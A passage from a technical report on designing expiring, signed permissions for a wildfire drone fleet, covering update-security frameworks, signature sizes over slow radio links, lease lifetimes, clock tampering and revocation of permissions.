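Software updates are open to the same attacks, since a computer that accepts an old version also gets back the flaws in that version. The Update Framework, a specification for securing update systems, dates from late 2009 and grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The Update Framework's *Security* page describes both rollback and indefinite freeze, and recommends that trust expire if nobody renews it. The framework divides signing among four roles, each with a rough counterpart in the wildfire fleet.

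| Role | What it signs | Counterpart in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that clients should trust for the other roles | The fire service's list of issuers |
| Targets | Descriptions of the files that a client may install | The permissions |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | The newest epoch number for each drone |
| Timestamp | A fingerprint of the newest snapshot, signed again at regular intervals | A short statement that the list of epoch numbers is current |

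The timestamp file is the first file a client downloads when it checks for updates, and often the only one. It is worth copying because it is small. If drone 5 flew past with a fresh signed statement that drone 4's newest permission is number 32, drone 4 could detect that number 31 was out of date, even though the relay had never delivered number 32. An attacker who controls every route to the client can still block updates, but the framework is meant to let the client detect that something is missing.

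Uptane adapts the framework to road vehicles, and its standard mentions autonomous aircraft as another possible use. Every signed file has an expiry date and a version number. When a vehicle's computer receives a new timestamp file, it checks the signature, then the version number, then the expiry date. A version number lower than the last one suggests a rollback attack, and an expiry date that has passed suggests a freeze attack.

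Uptane recommends raising the version number with each change but does not require it, and the vehicle accepts a number equal to the last one. If a ground station issued two different permissions numbered 31, the version check would not show which was newer, so a fleet has to require a higher number with every change.

Uptane also deals with a weakness of counters that only rise. An attacker who briefly obtains a signing key can issue a file with an enormous version number, after which the vehicle rejects every genuine file as a rollback. The Update Framework lists this as a fast-forward attack. When the root role replaces the stolen timestamp or snapshot key, an Uptane vehicle deletes the old files signed with that key, along with their version numbers. A fleet needs a similar way to restart its epoch numbers, controlled by a key that the ground station doesn't hold.

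The Update Framework does not use automated keys for any role that clients trust for the files they install. A ground station that renews permissions every four minutes cannot follow this rule. Carmakers faced a similar problem because they wanted to choose updates for each vehicle on demand. The Linux Foundation's slide presentation *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes earlier systems as offering either that flexibility or resistance to a stolen key, but not both. Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository holds descriptions of all available updates, signed with offline keys, and the director repository uses online keys to select updates for one vehicle. The vehicle's main computer installs an update only if the two repositories agree, so somebody who stole the director's key could choose among genuine updates but not add a new one.

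Combining fixed limits with renewable permissions works in much the same way, with an offline key to sign the limits and an online key to sign the permissions. A thief with the online key could still send the drones into the helicopter's path until the fire service replaced the key, so the online key needs protection too.

A car that receives expired update information abandons the update and keeps driving on the software it has, so carmakers using Uptane can choose short expiry times with little disruption. A fire service cannot simply copy those times, because a drone has to stop work when its permission expires.

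### Limits that people approve before departure

Signing the fixed limits offline also leaves time for several people to approve them. In Campbell's design for military sensors, representatives of command, legal and safety each sign a package before the mission. The package contains the limits on the platform's authority, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how to use force) in machine-readable form, and a schedule for reducing authority in steps during a long outage. For the wildfire fleet, the signatories could be the incident commander, an official who knows the airspace rules and a safety pilot.

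The package sorts decisions by their consequences. A sensor that is out of contact may carry out routine sensing and may classify targets within its limits. It may recommend an attack only under conditions the signatories approved beforehand. Carrying out an attack needs command approval, so the platform must hold a time-limited approval or wait. Several parties must agree to any policy change, and Campbell never authorises one while the platform is disconnected.

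That last rule is stricter than the cryptography requires, since a relay could in principle carry a new package with all three signatures to drone 4. It ensures that the limits on board are always the ones reviewers examined on the ground. The operator could still send drone 4 a renewal through a relay, because a renewal only selects from what the signatories have already approved.

Campbell acknowledges that the signatures cannot settle some questions. Turning rules of engagement into machine-readable limits takes legal and operational judgement that nobody can automate. A set of parameters may capture only part of a commander's intent, and a coalition's members may be subject to different laws. In a situation that the package doesn't cover, the platform falls back on a cautious response, but a person must decide whether caution was right. Suppose drone 4's camera picks up a family on a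 road just outside its area. The incident commander would want the drone to follow them, but the enforcement point would block it.

The signatories may also misread what they sign. A lawyer will probably read a summary, while the drone follows the machine-readable file. The fire service should therefore generate the summary from the file that the signatories sign, so that no one can edit either without changing the other.

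### How long a signature takes to send

Three large signatures take almost no time to send over a cable before take-off. During the flight they go over the radio link, and sending one takes eight times its length in bytes divided by the link's speed in bits per second. The table uses the 9,600 bits per second that Campbell assumes for a long-range radio. The last column gives the share of the link that the fleet would need to renew seven separate permissions every four minutes, counting only the signatures.

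| Signature scheme | Size | Time to send one | Share of link for seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 bytes | 0.05 s | 0.2% |
| FN-DSA-512 | 666 bytes | 0.6 s | 1.6% |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 2.8 s | 8% |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 6.5 s | 19% |

ECDSA is a widely used scheme based on elliptic curves, and the other three should resist attacks by quantum computers. The signature can be much larger than the rest of a message. In Campbell's example, replacing ECDSA with ML-DSA-65 and adding 60 bytes of permission data increases a sensor report from 123 bytes to 3,428.

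For routine reports, his sensors replace the signature with a 32-byte code that they compute from a shared secret. A ground station could protect permissions the same way, with a separate secret for each drone. But it could then no longer prove to an investigator who wrote a permission, because the drone holds the same secret and could have produced the code itself.

### Why quantum-resistant signatures matter here

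A large enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key. Every drone carries the ground station's public key, so an enemy with such a machine and one captured drone could sign permissions for the whole fleet. The US National Security Agency's timetable for national security systems, reproduced by Campbell, requires software and firmware signing to use only quantum-resistant algorithms by 2030. Constrained devices must do so by 2033, when a drone bought today may still be flying.

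Quantum-resistant signatures are less urgent than quantum-resistant encryption in one respect. An eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, but a drone won't act on a forged permission that has already expired. Long-lived keys deserve attention first, especially the root key whose public half is built into the aircraft. A civilian fleet on a slow link could reasonably use a quantum-resistant scheme for its root key and firmware now and sign ten-minute permissions with ECDSA for the time being, as long as it can update the drones to another scheme later. Old flight records would also need protection, since anyone able to compute the private key could forge a backdated permission.

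FN-DSA would be the obvious choice for a slow link, but NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017) page, last updated in June 2026, lists its standard as still in development. The same page dates the ML-DSA and SLH-DSA standards to August 2024. Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig (2025), in *FN-DSA for JOSE and COSE*, expected the FN-DSA standard in late 2026 or early 2027. NIST's Perlner, in *FIPS 206 Status Update*, singled out floating-point arithmetic as a difficulty. Campbell explains that signing with FN-DSA relies on very precise random sampling, which is hard to run on small processors without leaking information about the key through timing. This is a smaller problem for permissions than for sensor reports, because the ground station signs permissions and the drones only check them.

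### Where the keys are kept

The fire service should keep the root private key offline, preferably split so that several people must use it together. The ground station's key has to be online, so it should be kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without releasing it. An intruder who controls the station then can't copy the key but can still request signatures, so the module should also reject any permission lasting more than, say, ten minutes.

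Each drone needs its own private key to prove its identity and sign acknowledgements, and should keep it in a tamper-resistant chip. The drone also needs the right public keys, because an attacker who replaced the ground station's public key on drone 4 with their own could sign permissions that drone 4 would accept.

Much of this must be in place before take-off. Uptane's *Best Practices* lists what each vehicle computer needs at the start: a current set of signed files, a secure source of time and its own keys. A fleet can use nearly the same list, plus the latest epoch number.

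A drone can also miss key changes while it is offline. In Uptane, the old keys and the new keys must both sign each new root file, and the vehicle processes the root files one version at a time. If the fire service changed its root keys three times while a drone was in storage for the winter, the drone would need all three new root files, in order, before it could trust the latest ground station.

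### Keeping the enforcement point out of the agent's reach

These checks offer little protection if the flight software can rewrite the enforcement state. If they ran in the same program as the flight software, a fault or an intruder there could lower the stored epoch number, swap a public key or skip the checks. Campbell suggests separating them with a second microcontroller, a protected area of the main processor or a hypervisor, which is software that keeps programs on one computer apart. A separate microcontroller gives the clearest separation but adds weight and wiring. The other two options need less hardware but depend more on the software that maintains the boundary.

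The enforcement point must also be on the only route to the motors and camera. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes a second check where an action takes effect. The action must be impossible without that check's approval, so a component that only inspects requests doesn't qualify. If drone 4's camera also accepted commands directly from the flight computer, the flight software could take pictures without permission.

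The data for the checks also needs a separate route. If the heat and position readings reach the enforcement point through the flight computer, faulty flight software can report 40 °C and a height of 80 metres regardless of the actual values. McPhillips advises that an agent should not be the final judge of its own authority, and that the evidence for renewing it should be sufficiently independent of the agent. On a small drone this could mean adding a second satellite receiver and a direct wire from the heat sensor. This is a real expense, but a designer who can't afford a separate route should not count the conditions as protection against the flight software.

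### Three drafts that sign different things

Nelson, McPhillips, Kroehl and Das each published a design in 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months. It is not a standard, and its publication does not mean that the IETF has endorsed it. Each draft has one author. All four are intended for informational status, so nobody will have to follow them even if they become permanent documents.

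| | AgentEnvelope | Delegation Receipts | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The agent, with a key made for one action | The user who delegates the task | The issuer, often the user's organisation or a registry |
| What the signature covers | The action's payload | Allowed operations, prohibitions, time window and a fingerprint of the operator's instructions | A credential containing the mandate, the constraints and the period of validity |
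| What the checker needs | A public record of the action's terms | The receipt, a list of revocations and proof of entry in a public log | The issuer's public key and the credential |

In AgentEnvelope, the owner holds a secret root and computes a key from that root and the exact terms of an action. Changing any term would produce a different key, so a valid signature ties the agent to those terms. This would help an investigator reading drone 4's flight record. McPhillips treats the action's legitimacy, meaning whether it is still acceptable, as a separate question.

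Delegation Receipts suit a user who doesn't fully trust the company running an agent. An append-only log, a public record whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed, must confirm the receipt before any action begins. A fire service could log the permissions it signs before take-off, but it would have to log each renewal before sending it to drone 4. An outage between the ground station and the log would therefore stop renewals even while the radio worked. Users can also mark a receipt as needing an online revocation check, and an offline verifier must then refuse it.

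AAE comes closest to drone 4's permission because the issuer signs the terms in advance, and a checker that already holds the issuer's key can verify them without contacting the issuer. Kroehl based the format on a system that he says has been in production since March 2026. AAE requires Ed25519 signatures, which a large quantum computer could break. This is a drawback for aircraft with long service lives. Nelson's draft allows Ed25519 or ECDSA, and the examples in AgentEnvelope use another elliptic-curve scheme with the same weakness.

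A fleet would also need its own rule for what to do after a refusal. Nelson requires every refusal to include a safe alternative, which is to do nothing and write a log entry. That works for a program about to send a payment, but not for a drone in the air.

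## Setting how long it lasts, and keeping the clock reliable

The ten-minute lifetime of drone 4's permission has so far been arbitrary. A shorter lifetime would let the fire service clear the ridge sooner, but a longer one would let the drone keep working through more outages. Either way, the limit protects the helicopter only if the drone's clock is roughly right.

### A right that ends by itself

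Computer scientists call a right that expires automatically a lease. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) worked out the idea for files on a server. Workstations kept local copies of files to save time, which was safe only while nobody changed the originals. The server therefore gave each workstation a lease of, say, ten seconds on a file, and during that time nobody could change the file unless the workstation approved. If a workstation crashed or lost its connection, the server could still accept a change without reaching it, by waiting for the lease to run out. The fire service does the same when it holds the helicopter until 14:10, and short-lived website certificates rely on the same principle.

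A crashed server can recover in a similar way. It only needs the length of the longest lease it might have granted, and must wait that long before accepting changes. If the ground station failed at 14:03 and lost its records, the operator would still know that every ten-minute permission would expire by 14:13.

The holder never gets the full term, because the message takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton subtract both:

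usable term = max(0, term granted − message delay − allowance for clock error)

On a slow link, transmission delay can use up a permission's whole term. An SLH-DSA-128s signature takes 63 seconds to send at one kilobit per second, so a one-minute permission would expire before it finished arriving. Gray and Cheriton point out that such a lease is worse than none, because others must still wait for it to end while the holder gains nothing.

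Using measurements from an operating system called V, they calculated that a ten-second lease would cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked on every use. Total server traffic would be within 5 per cent of the level with leases that never expired, so longer leases would bring little benefit. A fire service can't use that figure, because the model assumes that failures are too rare to affect the average and that an expired lease requires only a quick exchange with the server. Drone 4 has outages all day, and an expired lease stops its survey until the link returns.

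One of their refinements does apply here. For widely read files that rarely change, the server extends all the leases with a single message. To change one of these files, it leaves that file out of the next message and waits for the file's leases to expire. The ground station could likewise broadcast one signed list of the permissions still in force, which needs one signature instead of seven. It could then end drone 4's permission by leaving it off the list.

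*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system that connects AI agents across cloud services and small devices, reports a test of five-second leases on a device running OpenWrt, a version of Linux for routers. When the experimenters renewed the leases every two seconds, the leased entries were present in all 240 checks. When they stopped renewing, the first check to find an entry missing came between 5.004 and 5.289 seconds after registration. Expiry is evidently easy to implement accurately. But the experimenters stopped the renewals deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often a poor link would interrupt them.

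### The trade-off in numbers

Let *L* be the lifetime of each permission, *d* the interval between renewals, and *e* the largest error in the drone's clock relative to the ground station's. The operator may change their mind just after signing a renewal, so the exposure window is at most *L* + *e*, however long the outage lasts. This limit doesn't depend on *d*, because each new permission lasts for *L* regardless of the previous one's age.

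The interval matters for false lapses. If an outage begins just before a renewal is due, the permission on board is already *d* old and has only *L* − *d* left. Suppose that outages follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, which means that an outage is as likely to end in the next minute whether it has lasted one minute or twenty. The chance that it lasts longer than a time *x* is then exp(−*x*/*m*). If the drone gets a renewal as soon as the link returns, and a few seconds of clock error don't matter, the worst-case chance that an outage causes a false lapse is

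exp(−(*L* − *d*)/*m*)

On the ordinary day, outages average 4 minutes. With a renewal every minute, the formula gives these figures:

| Lifetime | Worst-case chance of a false lapse per outage | Average needless standstill per outage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 37% | 88 seconds |
| 13 minutes | 5% | 12 seconds |
| 21 minutes | 0.7% | 2 seconds |

If each of the seven drones has ten outages a day, the five-minute lifetime causes up to 26 false lapses a day on average, the 13-minute one three or four a day, and the 21-minute one about one every two days. Cutting the chance of a false lapse to a tenth always requires another nine minutes of lifetime, which lengthens the exposure window by the same amount. A longer lifetime doesn't make the false lapses that still occur any shorter, because once the permission has lapsed, the drone waits another 4 minutes on average, whatever the value of *L*.

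More frequent renewals reduce false lapses without widening the exposure window. For a ten-minute permission, the worst-case chance of a false lapse is 22 per cent with renewal every four minutes and 11 per cent with renewal every minute. However, renewing more often adds traffic. If the ground station sent seven separate renewals every minute at 9,600 bits per second, their ML-DSA-65 signatures would take up a third of the link. The signature on a single broadcast for the whole fleet would take up less than 5 per cent.

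The bad day is much worse, because drone 4 receives a new permission only when it meets the ground station, every 20 minutes on average. If the gaps between meetings are also exponential, a 13-minute permission lapses before the next meeting 52 per cent of the time, and the drone spends about half the day without permission to work. Reducing the lapses to 5 per cent would require a permission lasting an hour, and the helicopter might then have to wait that long. No value of *L* avoids both problems, so the operator has to find another route for the renewals, such as through other drones, or accept the lost work.

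### Long outages and deliberate ones

Real outages may not follow an exponential distribution. Hilly ground could easily produce many short breaks and a few very long ones. Suppose 90 per cent of outages average 2 minutes and the other 10 per cent average 22. The overall mean is still 4 minutes, but the chances of a false lapse for lifetimes of 5, 13 and 21 minutes become 21, 6 and 4 per cent. Short lifetimes now produce fewer false lapses than under the exponential distribution, and long ones produce far more. Going from 13 to 21 minutes removes only a third of the remaining false lapses, where before it removed most of them. A fire service should therefore log the length of every outage and count how many exceed *L* − *d*, because the average alone can mislead.

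The formula is useless against a jammer, because the jammer decides how long the outage lasts. A longer lifetime forces the jammer to transmit for longer, which gives the fire service more time to find the transmitter, but it also lets the jammer block a withdrawal for longer. The limit of *L* + *e* on unwanted work still holds, because it doesn't depend on why the link is down.

### Different lifetimes for different actions

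The exposure window usually limits the lifetime. If the helicopter can wait no more than 15 minutes, and drone 4 needs 2 minutes to leave the ridge, then *L* + *e* can't exceed 13 minutes, even if a longer permission would prevent more false lapses.

Below that ceiling, a simple calculation helps. Suppose drone 4 has been out of contact for *t* minutes, and ask whether its permission should cover one more. If the operator has withdrawn the permission in the meantime, the extra minute does harm *h*. If not, it saves work worth *v*. If *q* is the chance of a withdrawal by then, the extra minute is worth having as long as *qh* is less than (1 − *q*)*v*. If withdrawals come at random, on average once every *W* minutes, then *q* = 1 − exp(−*t*/*W*), and the break-even point is

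*t* = *W* ln(1 + *v*/*h*)

If permission is withdrawn every 200 minutes on average, and a minute of unwanted flying is 20 times as bad as a minute of lost survey, the best time to keep flying after the link drops is 9.8 minutes. The permission's lifetime can be slightly longer, because the permission is already up to *d* old when the link drops. The length of the outages doesn't affect this result, because an extra minute of permission matters only if the link is still down, and this applies equally to the harm and the benefit. A poor link increases both kinds of loss, but it is not a reason to issue longer permissions.

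The answer does depend heavily on the action. In the table, the harm ratios are invented and *W* is 200 minutes throughout.

| Action | Harm of an unwanted minute, relative to a lost one | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph burnt ground that is closed to other aircraft | 2 | 81 minutes |
| Photograph the northern ridge | 20 | 9.8 minutes |
| Cross the helicopter's approach path | 200 | 1 minute |

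A one-minute permission is useful only while the link is up, so in practice drone 4 would cross the approach path only while in contact.

When the harm ratio is high, the break-even time is close to *Wv*/*h*, so doubling the harm roughly halves the lifetime. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a similar rule for software agents. They weight each kind of operation by how much it can change, then divide 60 minutes by the weight. Reading has a weight of 1 and gets up to 60 minutes, writing has a weight of 3 and gets up to 20, and changing settings or other people's access has a weight of 9, which would give just under 7. The paper presents a concept with illustrative numbers, and it stresses that the weights rank operations and don't estimate losses. A fire service would do better to estimate the harm directly, because taking the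 same photograph can be harmless over burnt ground and dangerous near the approach path.

In their simulated example, an agent requests write access to some code only when it is ready to make a change and gives up that access as soon as it finishes, so it holds it for 6 minutes instead of 20. Drone 4 can't do this behind the ridge because it can't contact anyone to request access.

A time limit doesn't help much with an action that takes seconds and can't be reversed. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of disclosing private data, and would either forbid such an action or require approval each time. For the wildfire fleet, using the marker flare is this kind of action.

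Software agents also need a limit on the number of actions, because they can do so much before even a short-lived permission expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* reports a simulation of an agent that made 100 calls in each time step. After permission was withdrawn, a credential that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 further calls, and one that ran out after 50 calls allowed 50. The simulation does little more than confirm the arithmetic, which correctly shows that a faster agent would still get only 50 calls. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines an agent's lease by a budget of protected actions instead of a deadline, and allows a deployment to use both. Drone 4 needs both, because with only a limit of 40 photographs, the drone could take the last one an hour later, and the helicopter pilot would not know when the ridge would be clear.

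### Reducing authority in steps

Campbell's design for military sensors includes a version of this for long disconnections, which he calls authority decay. The longer the platform goes without verifying its authority, the less it is allowed to do.

| Time since last verification | What the platform may still do |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | Everything that the signatories approved in advance |
| 24 to 48 hours | Sense, classify and report, but not recommend attacks |
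| 48 to 72 hours | Sense passively and report its status |
| More than 72 hours | Protect itself and transmit a beacon |

The hours are illustrative, and planners can change them for each mission. There has been no field test, so there is no evidence that 24 hours is a better first step than 12 or 36. The hours also fit his two scenarios badly. His drone swarm flies for 8 to 12 hours and would land before the first step. His ground sensor stays out for 30 days and may go weeks without contact. After three days of silence it would only transmit a beacon, but his targets for it include detection accuracy above 90 per cent on day 30.

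Campbell uses time since verification as a proxy for accumulated risk, because a disconnected platform cannot get a fresh assessment. It is a fair proxy for the chance that the issuer has changed its mind, provided such changes happen at a steady rate. That is why *q* rises with time in the calculation above. Over a wildfire, however, the rate is far from steady. An operator may want to withdraw half the permissions within five minutes if the wind turns, but on a still morning an hour-old permission may be as good as a new one.

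Other risks depend even less on how long contact has been lost. An enemy who captures a sensor can misuse it in the first hour, when it still has full authority. A tamper switch is a much better indicator of capture than a clock, and a heat reading is a much better indicator of where the fire is. Either could trigger an immediate reduction in authority. Contact with other disconnected drones is a weak substitute for contact with the issuer, because they can confirm drone 4's identity but may not have received the operator's latest decision.

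The order in which permissions expire is easier to justify than the number of hours each one lasts. The platform loses its most consequential powers first and keeps harmless ones longest, so it effectively holds several permissions with different lifetimes. For the wildfire fleet, the steps would be minutes apart. Drone 4 might lose access to the approach path after one minute out of contact, the ridge after ten and the burnt ground after eighty.

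### Slow clocks and fast clocks

A permission lasts longer than intended if the clock that enforces it is slow. Suppose drone 4's permission to take photographs expires at 14:10. If its clock is two minutes slow, the enforcement point allows photographs until 14:12, while the helicopter is on its way. If the clock is two minutes fast, the drone stops early, at 14:08.

At the ground station the effect is reversed. If its clock is a minute fast, the operator releases the helicopter when the real time is only 14:09. Gray and Cheriton describe both dangerous cases, a slow clock at the holder and a fast one at the server. In their setting the opposite errors cause only some extra messages. On a drone, a fast clock causes a false lapse, which an adversary may want in order to stop the survey.

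A permission can state its end in three ways, and each depends on different hardware.

| The permission ends | What the drone needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At a stated time, such as 14:10 UTC | A clock set to the right time | Somebody can set the clock back |
| After a stated period, such as ten minutes | A timer that runs at the right speed | A delayed message starts the period late |
| After a stated number of actions | A counter that survives a restart | There is no time limit |

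Setting the permission to last for a stated period requires the least of the clocks. Gray and Cheriton require only that the clocks drift apart at a known, limited rate, so the two sides don't have to agree on the time of day. But if drone 4 starts its timer when the message arrives, a relay that delays the message by an hour adds an hour to the exposure window. To prevent this, the drone can put a fresh random number in each renewal request and count the ten minutes from when it sent the request. The ground station includes that number in its signed reply, so it can't have signed the reply before the drone sent the request, and the drone's ten minutes end no later than the station's.

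When renewals are broadcast and requests are not possible, the permission can state an end time, and the enforcement point can start a timer for the remaining period as soon as the permission arrives. The permission expires when the clock reaches the end time or the timer runs out, whichever comes first, so setting the clock back after the permission arrives does not extend it.

### Drift and tampering

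Ordinary drift hardly matters to a ten-minute permission. A quartz clock with an assumed error of 20 parts per million gains or loses 12 milliseconds in ten minutes, 1.7 seconds in a day and 52 seconds in 30 days. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) gives 15 parts per million as the drift allowed by the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the internet's usual way of setting clocks.

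Poor calibration can cause much more clock error than the crystal itself. Bettinger and colleagues built their own version of Triad, a protocol that keeps time for programs running in a protected area of a processor. Even without an attack, its clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, because Triad compares the processor's speed with a reference for only a second or so, whereas NTP uses periods from 16 seconds to 36 hours. At that rate, an unattended sensor's clock would be wrong by almost five minutes after 30 days.

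A deliberate change to the clock can be far larger. Somebody with access to drone 4's software could set its clock from 14:12 back to 14:02 and make an expired permission valid again. Campbell considers the clock the main weakness of authority decay. His defences include a clock chip that detects interference and a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that holds counters that can only increase. The enforcement point could use such a counter to save the time once a minute and refuse any earlier time, so turning the clock back would gain an attacker less than a minute.

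However, the counter doesn't show how much time has passed, so it offers no protection against a clock that runs slow without going backwards. That clock may be the one in the security chip. Bettinger and colleagues note that whoever controls a TPM can change the speed of its clock by up to 32.5 per cent. At the slowest setting, ten minutes on the clock would take nearly 15 minutes of real time. Campbell advises against relying on authority decay for security-critical decisions where a platform lacks protected hardware. Such a platform should start with minimal authority and need a person's approval for anything consequential.

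The clock is easier to protect for software agents, because the service that receives their requests can enforce the time limit using its own clock. An agent can't change that clock even if it controls its own computer. If the check has to run on a computer that somebody else controls, the choice of processor matters. Intel deprecated the trusted-time function of SGX, its older protected area, in 2020. Bettinger and colleagues report that newer designs from Intel and AMD, which protect a whole virtual machine, also guard its time counter against the software that hosts it.

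A clock can also fail without tampering. If its backup battery dies, it may restart at 1 January 1970, and a permission that ends in August 2026 then appears to have 56 years left. Checking the permission's start time reveals the error, because 1970 is before the start. Campbell treats any reading earlier than the start of the mission as tampering, which leaves the platform with no authority. The platform then waits in safe mode for manual control or physical recovery. A drone in the air can't wait, so it needs a fallback that works without knowing the time.

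### Where the drone can get the time

Satellite navigation signals carry accurate time, but people can fake them. *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (Pearson, 2024) reports one such case. Ken Munro, founder of the security firm Pen Test Partners, told Reuters that false signals had set the clocks on a major Western airline's plane forward by years. The plane lost its encrypted communications, and engineers needed weeks to reset its systems. Munro didn't name the airline, so his account is hard to check.

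Pen Test Partners' *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) explains why recovery can be so slow. To protect against rollback, many receivers reject any date earlier than the one they hold, so after accepting a false future date they also reject the correct one. A drone with a counter that only rises could be caught in the same way. If a fake signal moved its clock to 2031, every permission would expire at once, and every renewal would already be expired when it arrived. If the enforcement point had saved the false date, it would keep rejecting permissions after the true signal returned. As with a forged epoch number, the fleet needs a way to reset the saved time with a message signed by a key that the ground station doesn't hold.

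Drone 4's own quartz clock can prevent most of this. If it was correct at take-off, it can't be more than two seconds off by evening, so a satellite time that differs by a minute must be wrong. The enforcement point should accept only corrections no larger than ordinary drift could produce. This also stops an attacker whose false signal falls a little further behind each minute.

The drone still needs a trustworthy time to start from. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol that gives the time to devices that may have no prior estimate of it. The device sends a random number, and a server signs a reply that covers the number, the current time and a margin of uncertainty. Because each request uses a new random number, an attacker can't replay an old reply. If a device asks several servers and their answers are inconsistent, it can prove this to others. In March 2026 the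 draft was waiting for publication as an experimental document, and Ladd and Dansarie write that evaluating the protocol will take operational experience.

An attacker can still delay the reply. If drone 4 set its clock to the time in a reply that had taken 20 seconds to arrive, the clock could be up to 20 seconds slow. The drone should add the whole 20 seconds, so that any error makes the clock fast and ends the permission early. Roughtime also works poorly over slow links, because requests should normally be at least 1,024 bytes long, which takes about eight seconds to send at one kilobit per second. A ground station could offer a shorter version of the same exchange. Neither version works behind the ridge, so the drone has to get the time before it loses contact.

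Drones that are out of contact with the ground station can compare clocks with each other, but a badly chosen rule for doing so can spread a wrong time through the fleet. In Triad, a machine that has lost track of the time requests it from its peers and adopts any answer later than its own last reading. Bettinger and colleagues showed that a single compromised machine with a fast clock could set the clocks of uncompromised machines far ahead, and that these machines then passed the wrong time to others. In the wildfire fleet, one captured drone could make every permission expire early.

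*TriHaRd* (2025) replaces that rule with consistency checks that tolerate some faulty peers. In tests on ordinary servers, it kept honest clocks within a millisecond of the correct time. A simpler rule for seven drones is to take the middle of the seven readings, because three false clocks can't push the middle value outside the range of the four honest ones. The protection fails when drone 4 can reach only two others and both are compromised, or when all seven drones have accepted the same false satellite signal.

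Since no time source is perfect, the enforcement point should keep a range of possible times. *LeaseGuard* (2025), a lease protocol for groups of database servers, relies on clocks whose uncertainty has a known limit. With such a clock, drone 4 would start work only when the earliest possible time had reached 14:00, and stop when the latest possible time reached 14:10. The operator would release the helicopter only when the earliest possible time at the ground station had passed 14:10. *Bodega* (2025), another database design, applies the same idea to periods by having the holder stop one margin early and the issuer wait one margin longer. As long as the true time stays within both ranges, drone 4 can't be working after the operator believes it has stopped.

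Checking expiry against a range of possible times shortens the working period, and the loss grows as the range widens during a long communications outage. For a sensor with a month-long permission and a clock that drifts by 20 parts per million, the loss is under a minute. If the clock resets to 1970, the range covers every possible time, so the enforcement point has to treat the permission as expired.

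## Withdrawing a permission early and getting the news to every agent

When the link is up, the operator can withdraw a permission before it expires. If the fire service calls in the helicopter at 14:03, withdrawing drone 4's permission stops its photographs within seconds instead of after seven minutes. The withdrawal message has to reach whichever component checks the permission, which for drone 4's camera is on the drone itself. If an enemy captures a drone, the message has to reach all the other drones, because the captured one may not obey.

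### What the issuer withdraws

An issuer may want to end a single permission, a right one agent has passed to another, an agent's membership of the fleet, or trust in a signing key.

| Withdrawal of | Example | Who signs it | Who must receive it | How long to keep the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permission | Clear the northern ridge | Ground station | Drone 4 | Until the permission would have expired |
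| A delegation | End drone 5's use of the relay on drone 6, which drone 4 passed on | Ground station | Drone 6 | Until the delegated token would have expired |
| An agent's identity | Exclude a captured drone | Fire service | Every other drone | Until its identity certificate expires |
| An issuer's key | Replace the ground station's stolen key | Holders of the root key | Every drone | Until every drone has the new list of issuers |

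Choosing wrongly between withdrawing an identity and withdrawing a single permission can do harm. If the operator cleared the ridge by withdrawing drone 4's identity, the other drones would stop relaying its messages, and it might never receive its next permission. If the operator withdrew only a captured drone's permission to take photographs, its captors could still use the drone to join the fleet's network.

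Withdrawing a delegated right should also end every right derived from it. If each step in the chain of delegation has its own identifier, drone 6 can enforce this by refusing a token when any step's identifier is on its revocation list. Separate identifiers also let the issuer cancel drone 5's copy and leave drone 4's in force.

Replacing an issuer's key ends every permission signed with the old one, even the genuine ones, because a thief with the old key could backdate a forgery. The ground station therefore needs to send new permissions along with the notice, or the whole fleet will stop work. If the fire service signs identity withdrawals with a different key, those withdrawals remain in force.

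Some fleets use changing pseudonyms so that eavesdroppers can't track a drone, which means that excluding a drone requires revoking all its pseudonyms. *P3CDA* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that lets administrators trace a malicious drone and revoke both its identity and its authorised pseudonyms. The scheme replaces the list of revoked drones with a cryptographic accumulator, a short value that represents a whole set and that members can use to prove they belong to it. In many accumulator designs, the remaining members need new proofs after a removal, so operators of a fleet with poor links should check whether an honest drone that has been out of contact could fail verification.

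### Lists, queries and notices

The issuer can publish a signed list of every permission it has withdrawn. A drone stores the list and checks it without using the radio, but the list is only as recent as the last copy received. Alternatively, the drone can ask about a permission just before using it. The answer is current, but drone 4 can't ask from behind the ridge. The issuer can also send a notice as soon as it withdraws a permission. This is the fastest method when the link works, but a drone that misses a notice can't tell that it missed one.

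If the issuer numbers its notices, a drone that receives number 7 after number 5 can detect that it missed one, but only once the later notice arrives. The issuer can also send the whole list each time it changes, so that one successful delivery makes up for every earlier failure. This is the best method for seven drones, because the list is short.

### Twenty years of checking website certificates

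The public web has tried all these methods on a far larger scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority. If somebody steals the site's private key, the authority revokes the certificate, and browsers need a way to detect the revocation. Authorities published lists of revoked certificates, but these could grow to many megabytes. They also offered the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser check a single certificate while it connects.

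Browsers that checked whether a certificate had been revoked generally accepted it when they got no usable answer, because refusing it would have blocked many legitimate websites. Chung and colleagues found in 2018 that 1.7 per cent of status requests failed at the network level and about 2 per cent more brought an unusable reply. An attacker who can present a stolen certificate can usually block the status query too, so the check gave little protection against such attackers. If drone 4 treated an unanswered query as approval, a jammer could defeat the check in the same way.

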